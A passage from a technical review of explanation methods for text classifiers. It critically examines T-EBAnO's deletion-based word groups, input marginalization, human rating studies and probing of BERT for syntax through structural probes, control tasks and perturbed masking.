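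Hase and colleagues accept that if the probability falls when a word is deleted, the deletion caused the fall, however strange the resulting text. They object that a classifier's response to unfamiliar text can depend on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights, while users expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. They imagine a classifier trained only on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for "awful", someone replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in its training. Suppose the classifier gives "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If its arbitrary output for the placeholder is 0.90, "awful" seems to matter little, but if it is 0.20, "awful" seems decisive.

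To make the classifier familiar with incomplete text, they also trained it on a copy of each text with only 5% to 50% of the words visible and the same label as the original. This reduced accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and greatly changed the deletion scores. The table shows comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with hidden words |
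|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Best of many random sets | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

All three scores fell by at least 15 points, which suggests that much of the effect of deletion on an ordinary classifier comes from the strangeness of the resulting text. Local search stayed clearly ahead. LIME and the random sets swapped places, although their confidence intervals overlap under both kinds of training.

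MLWE's average fall of 71% on IMDB, measured on an ordinary BERT classifier, may also be inflated, because deletions can leave broken text. The same problem affects the LIME and SHAP scores in that comparison, so MLWE's lead is more reliable than the size of the fall. The lead could still be inflated, because a method that picks the most damaging deletion out of hundreds is more likely to pick one whose effect comes partly from broken text.

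Retraining the predictor is often impractical when the aim is to explain an existing one, but how a word is removed also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to random words and measuring accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the word with a mask token or switched off attention to it, so that no other word's vector could draw on it. Deleting the word outright, as T-EBAnO does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more. Switching off attention needs only access to the predictor, which MLWE already requires, so it would be an easy improvement for BERT.

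### Replacing words with a language model

Another solution fills the gap with plausible words. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use a separate copy of BERT to estimate which words could occupy a position, and then average the predictor's output over them:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\, p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, $w$ is a possible replacement and $y$ is the class. The predictor gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with an empty placeholder lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so that word hardly affects the average and the comma gets little credit.

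The method addresses a weakness of deletion by using a separate model to replace words. This model isn't the predictor, even when the predictor is another BERT, and its biases can affect the explanation. Kim and colleagues' own measure replaces the highest-ranked words one by one and averages the remaining probability, so a lower score is better. On 700 film-review sentences, the method scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for the empty placeholder.

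That test also used replacement words from BERT. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) repeated it in *Double Trouble* and added a version that deletes the words instead of replacing them. They compared input marginalization with the simplest alternative, which deletes each word in turn and ranks words by how much the classifier's score falls. SST-2 contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, and e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

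| Dataset and how the test removes words | Deleting each word | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| SST-2, BERT's replacements | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI, BERT's replacements | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method wins when the test removes words the same way the method does. This is another reason to be cautious about MLWE's lead, because T-EBAnO deletes words both to choose its groups and to test them. Ventura and colleagues don't say how their version of SHAP removed words. If it used a placeholder, the mismatch with the test was another disadvantage for SHAP.

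On measures without this bias, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization beats plain deletion. One cause is that input marginalization scores predictable words near zero, however much the classifier relies on them. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a likelihood of 0.9997, so the method almost always replaces the word with itself. The score for "hot" stayed near zero even after the researchers replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers.

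Deleting a single word also does less damage than critics of plain deletion suggest. On the three datasets that Pham and colleagues used, it lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while LIME's copies, which are missing about half their words, lowered it by 16 to 26. Replacing the missing words in LIME's copies with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved LIME's results under ROAR, though it didn't bring them closer to the words that people had highlighted. MLWE usually deletes 20% to 30% of a text, which is more than one word but less than LIME deletes, so replacement words might help it more than they help single-word deletion.

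*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of editing a text so that BERT changes its label. Large language models wrote the most natural edits but often failed to change the label, while older methods that substitute words using BERT's internals usually succeeded. An external resource such as a large language model can therefore make the edited text more realistic without making the explanation better.

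### Repeated runs and later models

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can rank the same words differently. The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so the 5,000 copies in Ventura and colleagues' comparison should give less than half the noise of the 1,000 that Pham and colleagues used. MLWE's randomness comes from the starting point of K-means. MLWE tries several values of $K$, so a useful group that one partition splits may stay whole in another, which probably makes the final choice more consistent. Even if the starting point is fixed, the result could depend on which one was picked. Once MLWE has chosen a group, the group's nPIR doesn't vary, because deleting the same words from the same text gives the same probability.

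Ventura and colleagues trained only one classifier for each task in the comparison, and they don't report repeated runs of K-means or LIME, the number of texts, or a margin of error. Hase and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such scores vary. They used 500 texts and ten separately trained classifiers per dataset, and their 95% confidence intervals for LIME's comprehensiveness on ordinary classifiers extended about 3 to 6 points either side of the average. That much variation probably wouldn't erase MLWE's leads of 12 to 23 points, but the uncertainty could be much larger if Ventura and colleagues used only a few dozen texts.

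These 2022 results are from small classifiers and may not carry over to the much larger language models that now do many of the same tasks. MLWE's choice of BERT's last four layers has no obvious equivalent in a model with many more layers. A larger model may also respond differently to missing words, which would change the deletion scores of all three methods. Repeating the experiments on such a model would be more informative with the same number of runs for every method and the same number of words deleted from each text.

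## Human ratings and inspections of single predictions

A deletion test shows how removing the marked words affects the prediction, but not whether those words make sense to a reader. Ventura and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate T-EBAnO's word groups and examined several predictions one by one.

### The survey

The participants were 108 researchers and students from master's and PhD courses in computer science, and 76% described themselves as expert users of machine learning. They read 12 news items that BERT had classified by topic and 8 comments that the LSTM had classified for toxicity. For each text, Ventura and colleagues randomly picked one group of words with a high nPIR and one neutral group. Participants saw the text, the predicted label and its probability, and rated each highlighted group "very relevant", "relevant" or "not relevant". Each participant rated 40 groups,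 which gave 4,320 ratings in total.

The researchers counted the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, averaged them for each group and plotted the averages beside the nPIR values. They report a high correlation but give no coefficient. They also measured how far the participants agreed with one another, after merging "relevant" with "very relevant". Krippendorff's alpha, their measure, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

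where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. They obtained 0.65. If half the merged ratings were "relevant", two people answering at random would disagree 50% of the time, so an alpha of 0.65 means that two participants disagreed about 17.5% of the time. Merging the two answers removes any disagreement about how relevant a group was.

Comparing influential groups with neutral ones can produce a high correlation even if nPIR and the ratings are unrelated within each kind of group. Suppose the influential groups have an average nPIR of 0.9 and an average rating of 0.8, and the neutral groups average 0 and 0.2. If the two scores are unrelated within each kind, with standard deviations of 0.1 for nPIR and 0.15 for the ratings, the correlation across all the groups is about 0.87. The survey therefore supports using nPIR to separate words that matter from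 words that don't, but it gives little evidence that a group at 0.9 seems more relevant to people than one at 0.6.

The survey also used only texts that the predictor had classified correctly. People can tell which words make a football report a sports story without knowing anything about BERT, and when BERT is right, it has often relied on the same words. The result would be different for a predictor that relies on words people wouldn't expect. For example, when ULMFit labelled a news item about the Russian oil company Yukos as business, the most influential group of words (nPIR 0.993) included the name of the news agency Reuters. Participants would probably have rated "Reuters" irrelevant, and so given an accurate explanation a low rating. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a similar problem in a classifier of harmful content. The classifier's reliance on explicit words made the explanations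 look intuitive when it was right, but may have caused some of its errors.

The ratings are therefore evidence that the explanations are plausible on easy texts, but only weak evidence that they are faithful. Participants saw no other explanations, so the ratings also don't show whether T-EBAnO's groups are more convincing than explanations from LIME or SHAP.

A much smaller comparison suggests that people's judgements match a model's better for phrases than for single words. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the two authors marked the sentiment of words and phrases in 30 examples. The rank correlation between the first author's marks and the model's importance scores was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. They draw no firm conclusion because phrases were hard to label. MLWE's groups may be even harder to judge because their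 words can come from anywhere in the text.

### Predicting and correcting a classifier

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the classifier's output. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 participants and 20 texts from each of two datasets. The explanations highlighted words belonging to "concepts", themes that a method finds across many texts. Their own method, ECO-Concept, builds the concepts into a new classifier, while Cockatiel extracts them from an existing classifier's vectors.

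| Explanation | Correct predictions, beer reviews | Correct predictions, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Participants predicted better with every kind of explanation, but the study design probably exaggerates the benefit. They first classified the texts without explanations, so they had already read them once before seeing the explanations. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants could often read the answer from them. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because there were only 60 answers per method and dataset, with three people answering each question. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer on beer reviews and two on AG News.

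Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of people to predict a classifier's labels. The models were given explanations only for a set of example texts, not for the new texts they were tested on, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The classifier had mislabelled half the new texts, so a model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and the class names, the models scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations raised these scores only slightly, with the clearest gains on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

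When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", a fake explanation that simply named the predicted class scored higher than every real concept method. An explanation can therefore score highly by giving away the label without describing how the classifier works. People may use explanations differently from language models, but the same weakness could account for part of the improvement that Sun and colleagues measured. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra texts that the classifier got wrong, which would also have improved the T-EBAnO survey.

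People's impressions are a poor guide to whether they can correct a classifier. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants adjusted the list of words that a text classifier marked as most relevant to a topic. Compared with simpler feedback, this had no measurable effect on their trust in the classifier or on how accurate they thought it was. In every condition, participants thought the classifier became more accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. In the T-EBAnO survey, 79% of participants rated the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but this doesn't show that they learned anything true about the classifier.

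### A review that depended on "there"

One prediction that Ventura and colleagues inspected was wrong, so the survey would have excluded it. In a film review of about 260 words, the reviewer complains that the film borrows too much from others but recommends it and gives it 7 out of 10. The correct label is positive, but BERT labelled the review negative with a probability of 0.99. MLWE's best group consisted of the two occurrences of "there", in "How many movies are there" and "there is enough to make it interesting". Deleting them flipped the label. The nPIR was 0.651, so the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.37.

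Ventura and colleagues conclude that a user has good reason to doubt this prediction. That seems right whatever the cause, because such a confident label shouldn't depend on two words that express no opinion. But BERT may not have learned to treat "there" as a sign of a bad review. The deletion leaves "Despite its downfalls is enough to make it interesting", and the broken grammar may have changed the prediction. T-EBAnO also tries hundreds of deletions on a review this long, so it may have found an odd one by chance.

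Rewording the review grammatically without "there" could help decide between these explanations, for example by using "How many movies can you think of" and "it has enough to make it interesting." If the probability fell as far with these changes, broken grammar could not be the cause. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this kind of test in *UNMASK*. One language model rewrites a text to remove a given feature while keeping the meaning, a program checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. A feature counts as one the classifier uses only if removing it significantly lowers the predicted probability on average across many texts.

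Two other deletions also flipped this review's label. One removed one complete sentence (nPIR 0.663), which is better evidence of what BERT used because the rest of the text stayed intact. The other removed all the adjectives (nPIR 0.884). Ventura and colleagues treat this as a further warning sign because the adjectives include general words such as "many", "other" and "big". But the adjectives should also include "bad", which occurs twice in the review, so the result doesn't show that BERT relied on the general words.

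### Adjectives and verbs together

BERT correctly labelled another review negative with a probability of 0.99. Deleting only the adjectives or only the verbs had little effect, but deleting both reversed the label. The probabilities below follow from the reported nPIR values.

| Deleted words | nPIR | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Verbs | 0.137 | 0.91 |
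| Adjectives and verbs | 0.915 | 0.08 |
| One sentence | 0.638 | 0.39 |
| MLWE's best group | 0.899 | 0.10 |

The adjectives and verbs seem to have been redundant, because BERT still classified the review as negative when only one of the two groups was deleted. This explanation is simpler and fits the numbers better than Ventura and colleagues' inference that BERT combines words into more complex concepts, which then determine the label. If the prediction had depended on having both groups together, deleting either one would have lowered the probability sharply. The joint effect is 0.99 − 0.91 − 0.99 + 0.08 = −0.83. It would be positive for a combination like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

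Damage to the text could also explain part of the result, since removing adjectives and verbs leaves almost no complete sentences. But damage alone rarely has so large an effect, since deleting random groups of words from film reviews changed BERT's output little on average. A classifier that has lost most of its evidence should have low confidence, but BERT classified the remaining fragments as positive with 92% confidence. It may have responded to leftover nouns such as "love", or it may behave unpredictably on text this damaged.

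The deleted sentence, which says that classic films always "trivialized" marriage, is again the clearest evidence. "Trivialized" is also in the other two groups that flipped the label. Ventura and colleagues point out that the verb group also contains the word but had little effect, and conclude that no single word was responsible. They could have checked this directly with one run that deleted only "trivialized".

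### Adding up explanations for a class

One review can't show whether a predictor has a general habit. T-EBAnO therefore combines its local explanations into two scores for each word and class, which Ventura and colleagues had already introduced in the 2021 preprint. For each text, it takes the MLWE group with the highest nPIR for the predicted class. The Global Absolute Influence (GAI) of word $w$ for class $c$ is then

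$$\text{GAI}(c, w) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{d} n_w(d)\,\max\big(0,\ \text{nPIR}(d)\big)$$

The sum covers the $N_c$ texts that the predictor assigned to class $c$. For each text $d$, $n_w(d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the top group, and $\text{nPIR}(d)$ is the group's score. Different forms of a word, such as "movie" and "movies", count as one word. If "stupid" occurs once in the top groups of two out of four toxic comments, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, its GAI is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. A word that occurs several times in a group counts each time, so its GAI can exceed 1.

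Global Relative Influence (GRI) subtracts the word's average score for the other classes. With $C$ classes,

$$\text{GRI}(c, w) = \max\left(0,\ \text{GAI}(c, w) - \frac{1}{C - 1}\sum_{c' \neq c}\text{GAI}(c', w)\right)$$

A word that matters equally to every class has a high GAI and a GRI of zero.

Both scores give every word in a group the group's full nPIR. In the "very awful" review, "was" and "movie" would each get 0.984, the same as "awful". Choosing the group by nPIR alone, with no penalty for size, makes this worse. Subtracting the other classes' scores removes only some of this noise. In the film reviews, "film" has a GAI of 0.60 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative", so its GRI for "positive" is 0.35, about twice that of "great" at 0.17. (The paper prints 0.35 for "movie" and 0.11 for "film", but its GAI values give the reverse.) "Film" is not a stronger sign of praise than "great",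 so a GRI is a reason to investigate a word but doesn't measure how strongly the predictor relies on it.

### A surname, social groups and "book"

The scores did point to several words that deserve investigation. The table gives their GRI next to that of words one would expect.

| Label | Expected words | Words that suggest a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment | stupid 0.31, idiot 0.17, ignorant 0.12 | Politician-1 0.28, white 0.15, black 0.10, woman 0.10, gay 0.06 |
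| Negative film review | worst 0.07, bad 0.06, awful 0.05 | book 0.07 |

The evidence is strongest for the politician's surname. With about 1,100 toxic comments, a score of 0.28 means the name occurred around 300 times in the top groups. The LSTM also rated "Politician-1 is an intellectual" as toxic, although the sentence contains no insult. Replacing the surname with an ordinary one in many comments would be a direct test that leaves the grammar intact. Ventura and colleagues suggest such replacements for names, gender and minorities but leave them to future work.

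Words for social groups are harder to judge, because people who attack a group usually name it. One comment that the LSTM labelled toxic contains "black man" and "woman" as well as "fool" and "intolerant". T-EBAnO deleted these words together, so the result doesn't show which ones affected the prediction. Ventura and colleagues call this prediction trustworthy, but they treat similar words in the class-wide scores as possible signs of prejudice.

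Harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags are more informative, since they contain no attack. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used SHAP to examine such errors in commercial moderation systems. "Gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" were among the words that contributed most to the false alarms. This makes bias a more likely explanation of the toxicity LSTM's scores, though it doesn't prove that the LSTM is biased too.

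The evidence for "book" is much weaker. With about 200 negative reviews, a score of 0.07 amounts to about 14 occurrences, and three reviews that each mention "book" five times would be enough to produce it. Ventura and colleagues found that reviews in the dataset of films based on books tended to be negative, often because the original was more detailed. This explains how BERT could have learned the association, but doesn't show whether BERT uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava found no surface features that their sentiment classifiers relied on, even though some were correlated with the labels. But they tested only features that a language model had proposed, on classifiers they had trained themselves, so "book" could still matter to the BERT that Ventura and colleagues examined. Rewording a few dozen reviews to avoid the word would be a practical test.

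## Reading word relations with and without a trained probe

T-EBAnO's word scores can flag "book", but they don't show how BERT relates that word to the rest of a review. Researchers who study relations between words inside a network often start with grammar, because linguists have already marked the correct relations in many thousands of sentences. They usually train a probe to find those relations in the hidden vectors. Some researchers avoid this because a pattern the probe finds may come from the probe itself. Ventura and colleagues avoid a trained explainer for much the same reason.

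### Distances in a parse tree

A dependency parse links every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In "Critics hated this film", the root is "hated". "Critics" and "film" depend on it, and "this" depends on "film". These links form a tree, and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of links between them. "Hated" is one link from "film" and two from "this", although "hated" and "this" are next to each other in the sentence.

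Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden vectors contain these distances. The vectors have to hold a lot of other information too, so their structural probe first multiplies each one by a learned matrix $B$:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^T \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training on parsed newspaper sentences adjusts $B$ so that the squared distance between any two words is as close as possible to the number of steps between them in the parse. For a new sentence, the probe's parse is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The table gives the share of links that match the linguists' parse, ignoring direction. ELMo is a language model built from LSTMs.

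| Vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (each word joined to its neighbour) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network shows why a high score is ambiguous. Its weights are random, so it has learned no grammar, but it mixes nearby words into each vector, and the probe learns enough from the mixture to beat the neighbour rule by 11 points. Some of the success on BERT may also come from the probe's training. ELMo's first layer is the fairest comparison because it is the same size as the untrained network. Its 17-point lead is good evidence that ELMo's training put information about syntax into the vectors.

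Hewitt and Manning also found that $B$ can reduce each vector to 64 or 128 numbers without making the parses worse. Each BERT base vector has 768 numbers, so syntax may take up only a small part of it. K-means could easily miss a relation encoded in such a small part, as it did in the earlier example with "superb" and "dreadful". The structural probe can find that part only because it learns from correct parses.

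The score also depends on how the probe reads the vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a more traditional parser that has the same small set of parameters. The parser found more correct links in seven of nine languages, and led by 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning expected that a deeper network would parse better still. They chose a restrictive probe to test whether one linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words match the tree.

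### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is a probe that labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same 45, so "film" might always have label 17 and "movie" label 4. Grammar and meaning don't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

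| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real labels, but by 21.6 points on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, since it could have reached much of that score by memorizing words. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units makes it somewhat less able to memorize and barely lowers its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help.

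They ran a similar test on dependency links, with a control task in which each word always attaches to itself, the first word or the last word. The large network predicted 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones. A simpler probe predicted 89.0% and 82.4%, so even its selectivity was just 6.6 percentage points.

Control tasks can change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). One explanation is that the probe can identify the word more easily from a first-layer vector and use that to guess the part of speech, while on the second layer it has to rely more on what the network computed from context.

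There are two good objections to treating selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters could solve the control task by storing the random label of every training word and guessing the most common label for any new word. A high control score therefore shows that a probe can recognize words, not that it can learn grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results also show this, since the same linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second.

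The control is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, because a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode a property. Selectivity is a reasonable first check, but the two objections make it less conclusive than that.

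### Masking words in pairs

*Perturbed Masking* avoids the problem by training no probe at all. It masks word $x_i$, then masks $x_j$ as well, and measures how far the vector at the first position moves:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\big)$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the vector at position $i$, the backslash means "with these words masked", and $d$ is the Euclidean distance. A large value means that $x_j$ strongly influenced what BERT computed for $x_i$. The influence of $x_i$ on $x_j$ can be different.

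The following table uses invented values for "Critics hated this film". Each cell shows how far the vector for the row's word moves when the method also masks the column's word.

| Vector that moves | Critics | hated | this | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | – | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| hated | 4 | – | 1 | 5 |
| this | 1 | 2 | – | 7 |
| film | 2 | 6 | 8 | – |

To turn the matrix into a tree, the method assumes that a word depends on a word that strongly influences it. Attaching each word to its strongest influence can create a loop. Here, "this" would depend on "film" and "film" on "this". A parsing algorithm avoids loops by finding the complete tree with the highest total influence. If the root is "hated", the best tree attaches "Critics" to "hated" (6), "film" to "hated" (6) and "this" to "film" (7), for a total of 19. If "film" were attached to "this" (8) instead, the highest possible total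 would be 16, with "this" attached to "hated" (2) and "Critics" to "hated" (6). The tree with a total of 19 is also the linguists' parse.

A sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ runs with one word masked and $n(n-1)/2$ with two. Each pair needs only one run because masking both words gives the influence in both directions. The example therefore takes 10 runs, and a text of 100 words takes 5,050, which is about 23 times as many as T-EBAnO uses with merged pairs for a text of that length. A deletion test would still be needed to show which relations affect a classifier's prediction.

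### Scores against simple rules

The researchers compared the trees with linguists' parses on a collection of very short newspaper sentences and on 1,000 sentences from a public set. They gave every method the correct root. A link counted as correct only if it also had the right direction.

| Method | Newspaper sentences | Public set |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| Perturbed masking, using the change in the word's predicted probability | 52.7% | 34.1% |
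| Perturbed masking, allowing links to cross | 51.5% | 33.2% |
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| Each word depends on the previous one | 20.6% | 10.7% |
| Perturbed masking on BERT with random weights | 16.9% | 10.2% |

The most convincing result is that the same masking and parsing algorithm find almost nothing in a BERT with random weights, so the trees must reflect something BERT learned. But they don't match the linguists' grammar much better than the next-word rule does. On the public set, the main version of the method beats this rule by 6.7 points, and both variants do worse than the rule. The method has no learned parameters, but the main version leaves out crossing links because English sentences rarely have them. Its lead therefore depends partly on what its designers already knew about English.

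The researchers also used the matrix to divide sentences into nested phrases. Their procedure splits a sentence where the average influence is high within each part and low between the parts, then splits each part the same way. The baseline is a right-branching tree, which always separates the first word from the rest, as in "Critics (hated (this film))". On a standard test set, where 100 is a perfect match, the matrix scored 42.1 with a built-in preference for right-branching trees and 41.2 without it. The baseline scored 39.8. The matrix was better than the baseline at finding noun phrases (44.6% against 25.0%) but worse at finding verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%).

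For whole documents, the method masks one clause or similar unit at a time. It found 34% of the links between these units in scientific abstracts, compared with 6% for BERT with random weights. A baseline that attaches every unit to the previous one found 41.5%.

### The reply to the reviewers

Reviewers of *Perturbed Masking* called these results underwhelming. The researchers replied that nothing guaranteed a close match with linguists' trees, because the method never received any. In their view, the method finds the syntax BERT developed on its own, and the scores are a lower bound on what BERT has learned. They add that weak scores don't show that trained probes are wrong.

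This is a fair reply to the charge that the method failed, because linguists disagree about some links and the method sometimes chooses a defensible alternative. In "It closed on Sunday", it made "Sunday" depend on "on", while the official parse has "on" depend on "Sunday". When the researchers ignored direction, the method's lead over the next-word rule on the public set grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points. However, if any disagreement can count as BERT's own syntax, comparisons with linguists' trees can't show that the method is wrong, so it needs some other test.

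The researchers used a sentiment task for this. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", a classifier has to label the opinion of the fajitas as negative and the opinion of the salads as positive. An existing network does this by giving more weight to words close to "fajitas" or "salads" in a parse tree. The researchers replaced the usual trees from the spaCy parser with trees from BERT's influence matrix. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

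| Source of the distances | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's influence matrix | 75.99% | 81.21% |
| spaCy's parser | 76.08% | 80.98% |
| Position in the sentence, no tree | 75.23% | 81.12% |
| A chain of neighbouring words | 74.39% | 80.82% |

Classifiers trained on BERT's trees do as well as those trained on spaCy's, which the researchers take as a sign that BERT's trees are useful even where they depart from linguists' trees. The results support a weaker conclusion, because the task may need only a rough idea of which words are near each other. On restaurant reviews, all four versions score within 0.4 points of one another, and a chain that ignores grammar does nearly as well as a parser that agrees with linguists on 94.5% of links. The experiment also provides little evidence about explanation, because the researchers trained a new classifier on the trees and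 didn't test whether an existing sentiment classifier relies on the relations in the matrix.

Even so, the matrix can capture relations between words that MLWE's groups miss. "Not" can strongly influence the vector for "bad" even when the two words' vectors are far apart, in which case K-means would be unlikely to group them. Grouping words by how much they influence each other could put such pairs in the same group, so that they are deleted together. One difficulty is that BERT's second round of training, on labelled examples, normally includes no masked words, so a finished classifier may respond to them less predictably than the original BERT.

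### Clustering vectors that have labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, keep the labels but try to avoid training a classifier. They object that results depend on the choice of probe, and that even the same probe can vary by about 8 points between training runs. Their method examines the regions that the labelled vectors occupy. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label.

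Suppose each word's vector is a single number. Four nouns are at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and a verb is at 5. The method merges the nouns at 1 and 2 into one cluster and the nouns at 8 and 9 into another. It can't merge all four, because the region from 1 to 9 would include the verb. This leaves three clusters for two labels, so no single cut can separate the nouns from the verb. With one cluster per label, a linear classifier could have fitted the data.

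For 17 parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave 17 clusters. RoBERTa large, a later relative of BERT, gave 1,487, although a linear classifier could still label 99.97% of its training examples correctly. A high cluster count can therefore make a nearly linear arrangement look much more complicated than it is. A low count can also mislead, because with 768 numbers per vector, a linear boundary can separate almost any 769 points, even if the labels are random. In a small dataset, one cluster per label may show only that the vectors have many dimensions.

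The distances between clusters are more informative. Zhou and Srikumar sorted pairs of labels into three groups by distance, and over 93% of the best classifier's errors on every task came from the closest group. They also measured the smallest distance between clusters in BERT's last layer before and after further training on each task. For the roles of prepositions, this distance rose from 0.78 to 4.23 while the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.6%. This somewhat supports MLWE's use of vectors from a finished classifier, because further training seems to move the vectors apart according to the task's labels. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) later used the same tool to compare vectors from further-trained models on training and test examples.

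DirectProbe involves more training than its description suggests. It measures the distance between two clusters by fitting a linear classifier that separates them and taking the width of the gap. Unlike MLWE, it also needs a label for every vector. A user who wants to know why BERT classified a film review as negative has a label for the whole review, but usually not for each word.

### Why train a probe at all

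The best argument for trained probes is that a network can store information in a form that simple comparisons miss. For example, a network might use two numbers to record whether a word falls under a negation, with matching signs meaning that it does.

| Vector | Under a negation? |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes |
| (−1, −1) | Yes |
| (1, −1) | No |
| (−1, 1) | No |

Each vector is closer to both vectors of the opposite kind (distance 2) than to the other vector of its own kind (about 2.8), so k-means with two groups would put one negated word and one ordinary word in each. A linear probe could classify at most three of the four vectors correctly, while a small network with a hidden layer could classify all four. The predictor's later layers could decode this information as that network does, but a method that relies on distance would miss it.

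Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, the best network predicted 92.8% of dependency links and the simpler probe 91.0%. They conclude that the simpler probe can't extract some of the information about syntax. But the network's selectivity was only 3.0, against 7.9 for the simpler probe, so memorization could explain some of the network's lead.

A trained probe can also find information that makes little difference to what a model does. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) describes language models trained on text with scrambled word order. Some of them scored about as well as a normal model on trained probes but markedly worse on tests without a trained probe, which check whether the model gives the correct form of a word a higher probability than an incorrect one. The second kind of test is more relevant to explaining a prediction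 because it measures behaviour. The structural probe's high score on BERT likewise doesn't show whether a sentiment classifier built on BERT uses any of that syntax.

A trained probe helps explain a classifier mainly by suggesting where to look. If it detects negation in some part of the vectors, a researcher can alter that part and see whether the class probability changes. T-EBAnO's groups must also be tested against the output, but this is easier because deleting a word requires no further knowledge of the vectors.

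### Newer language models

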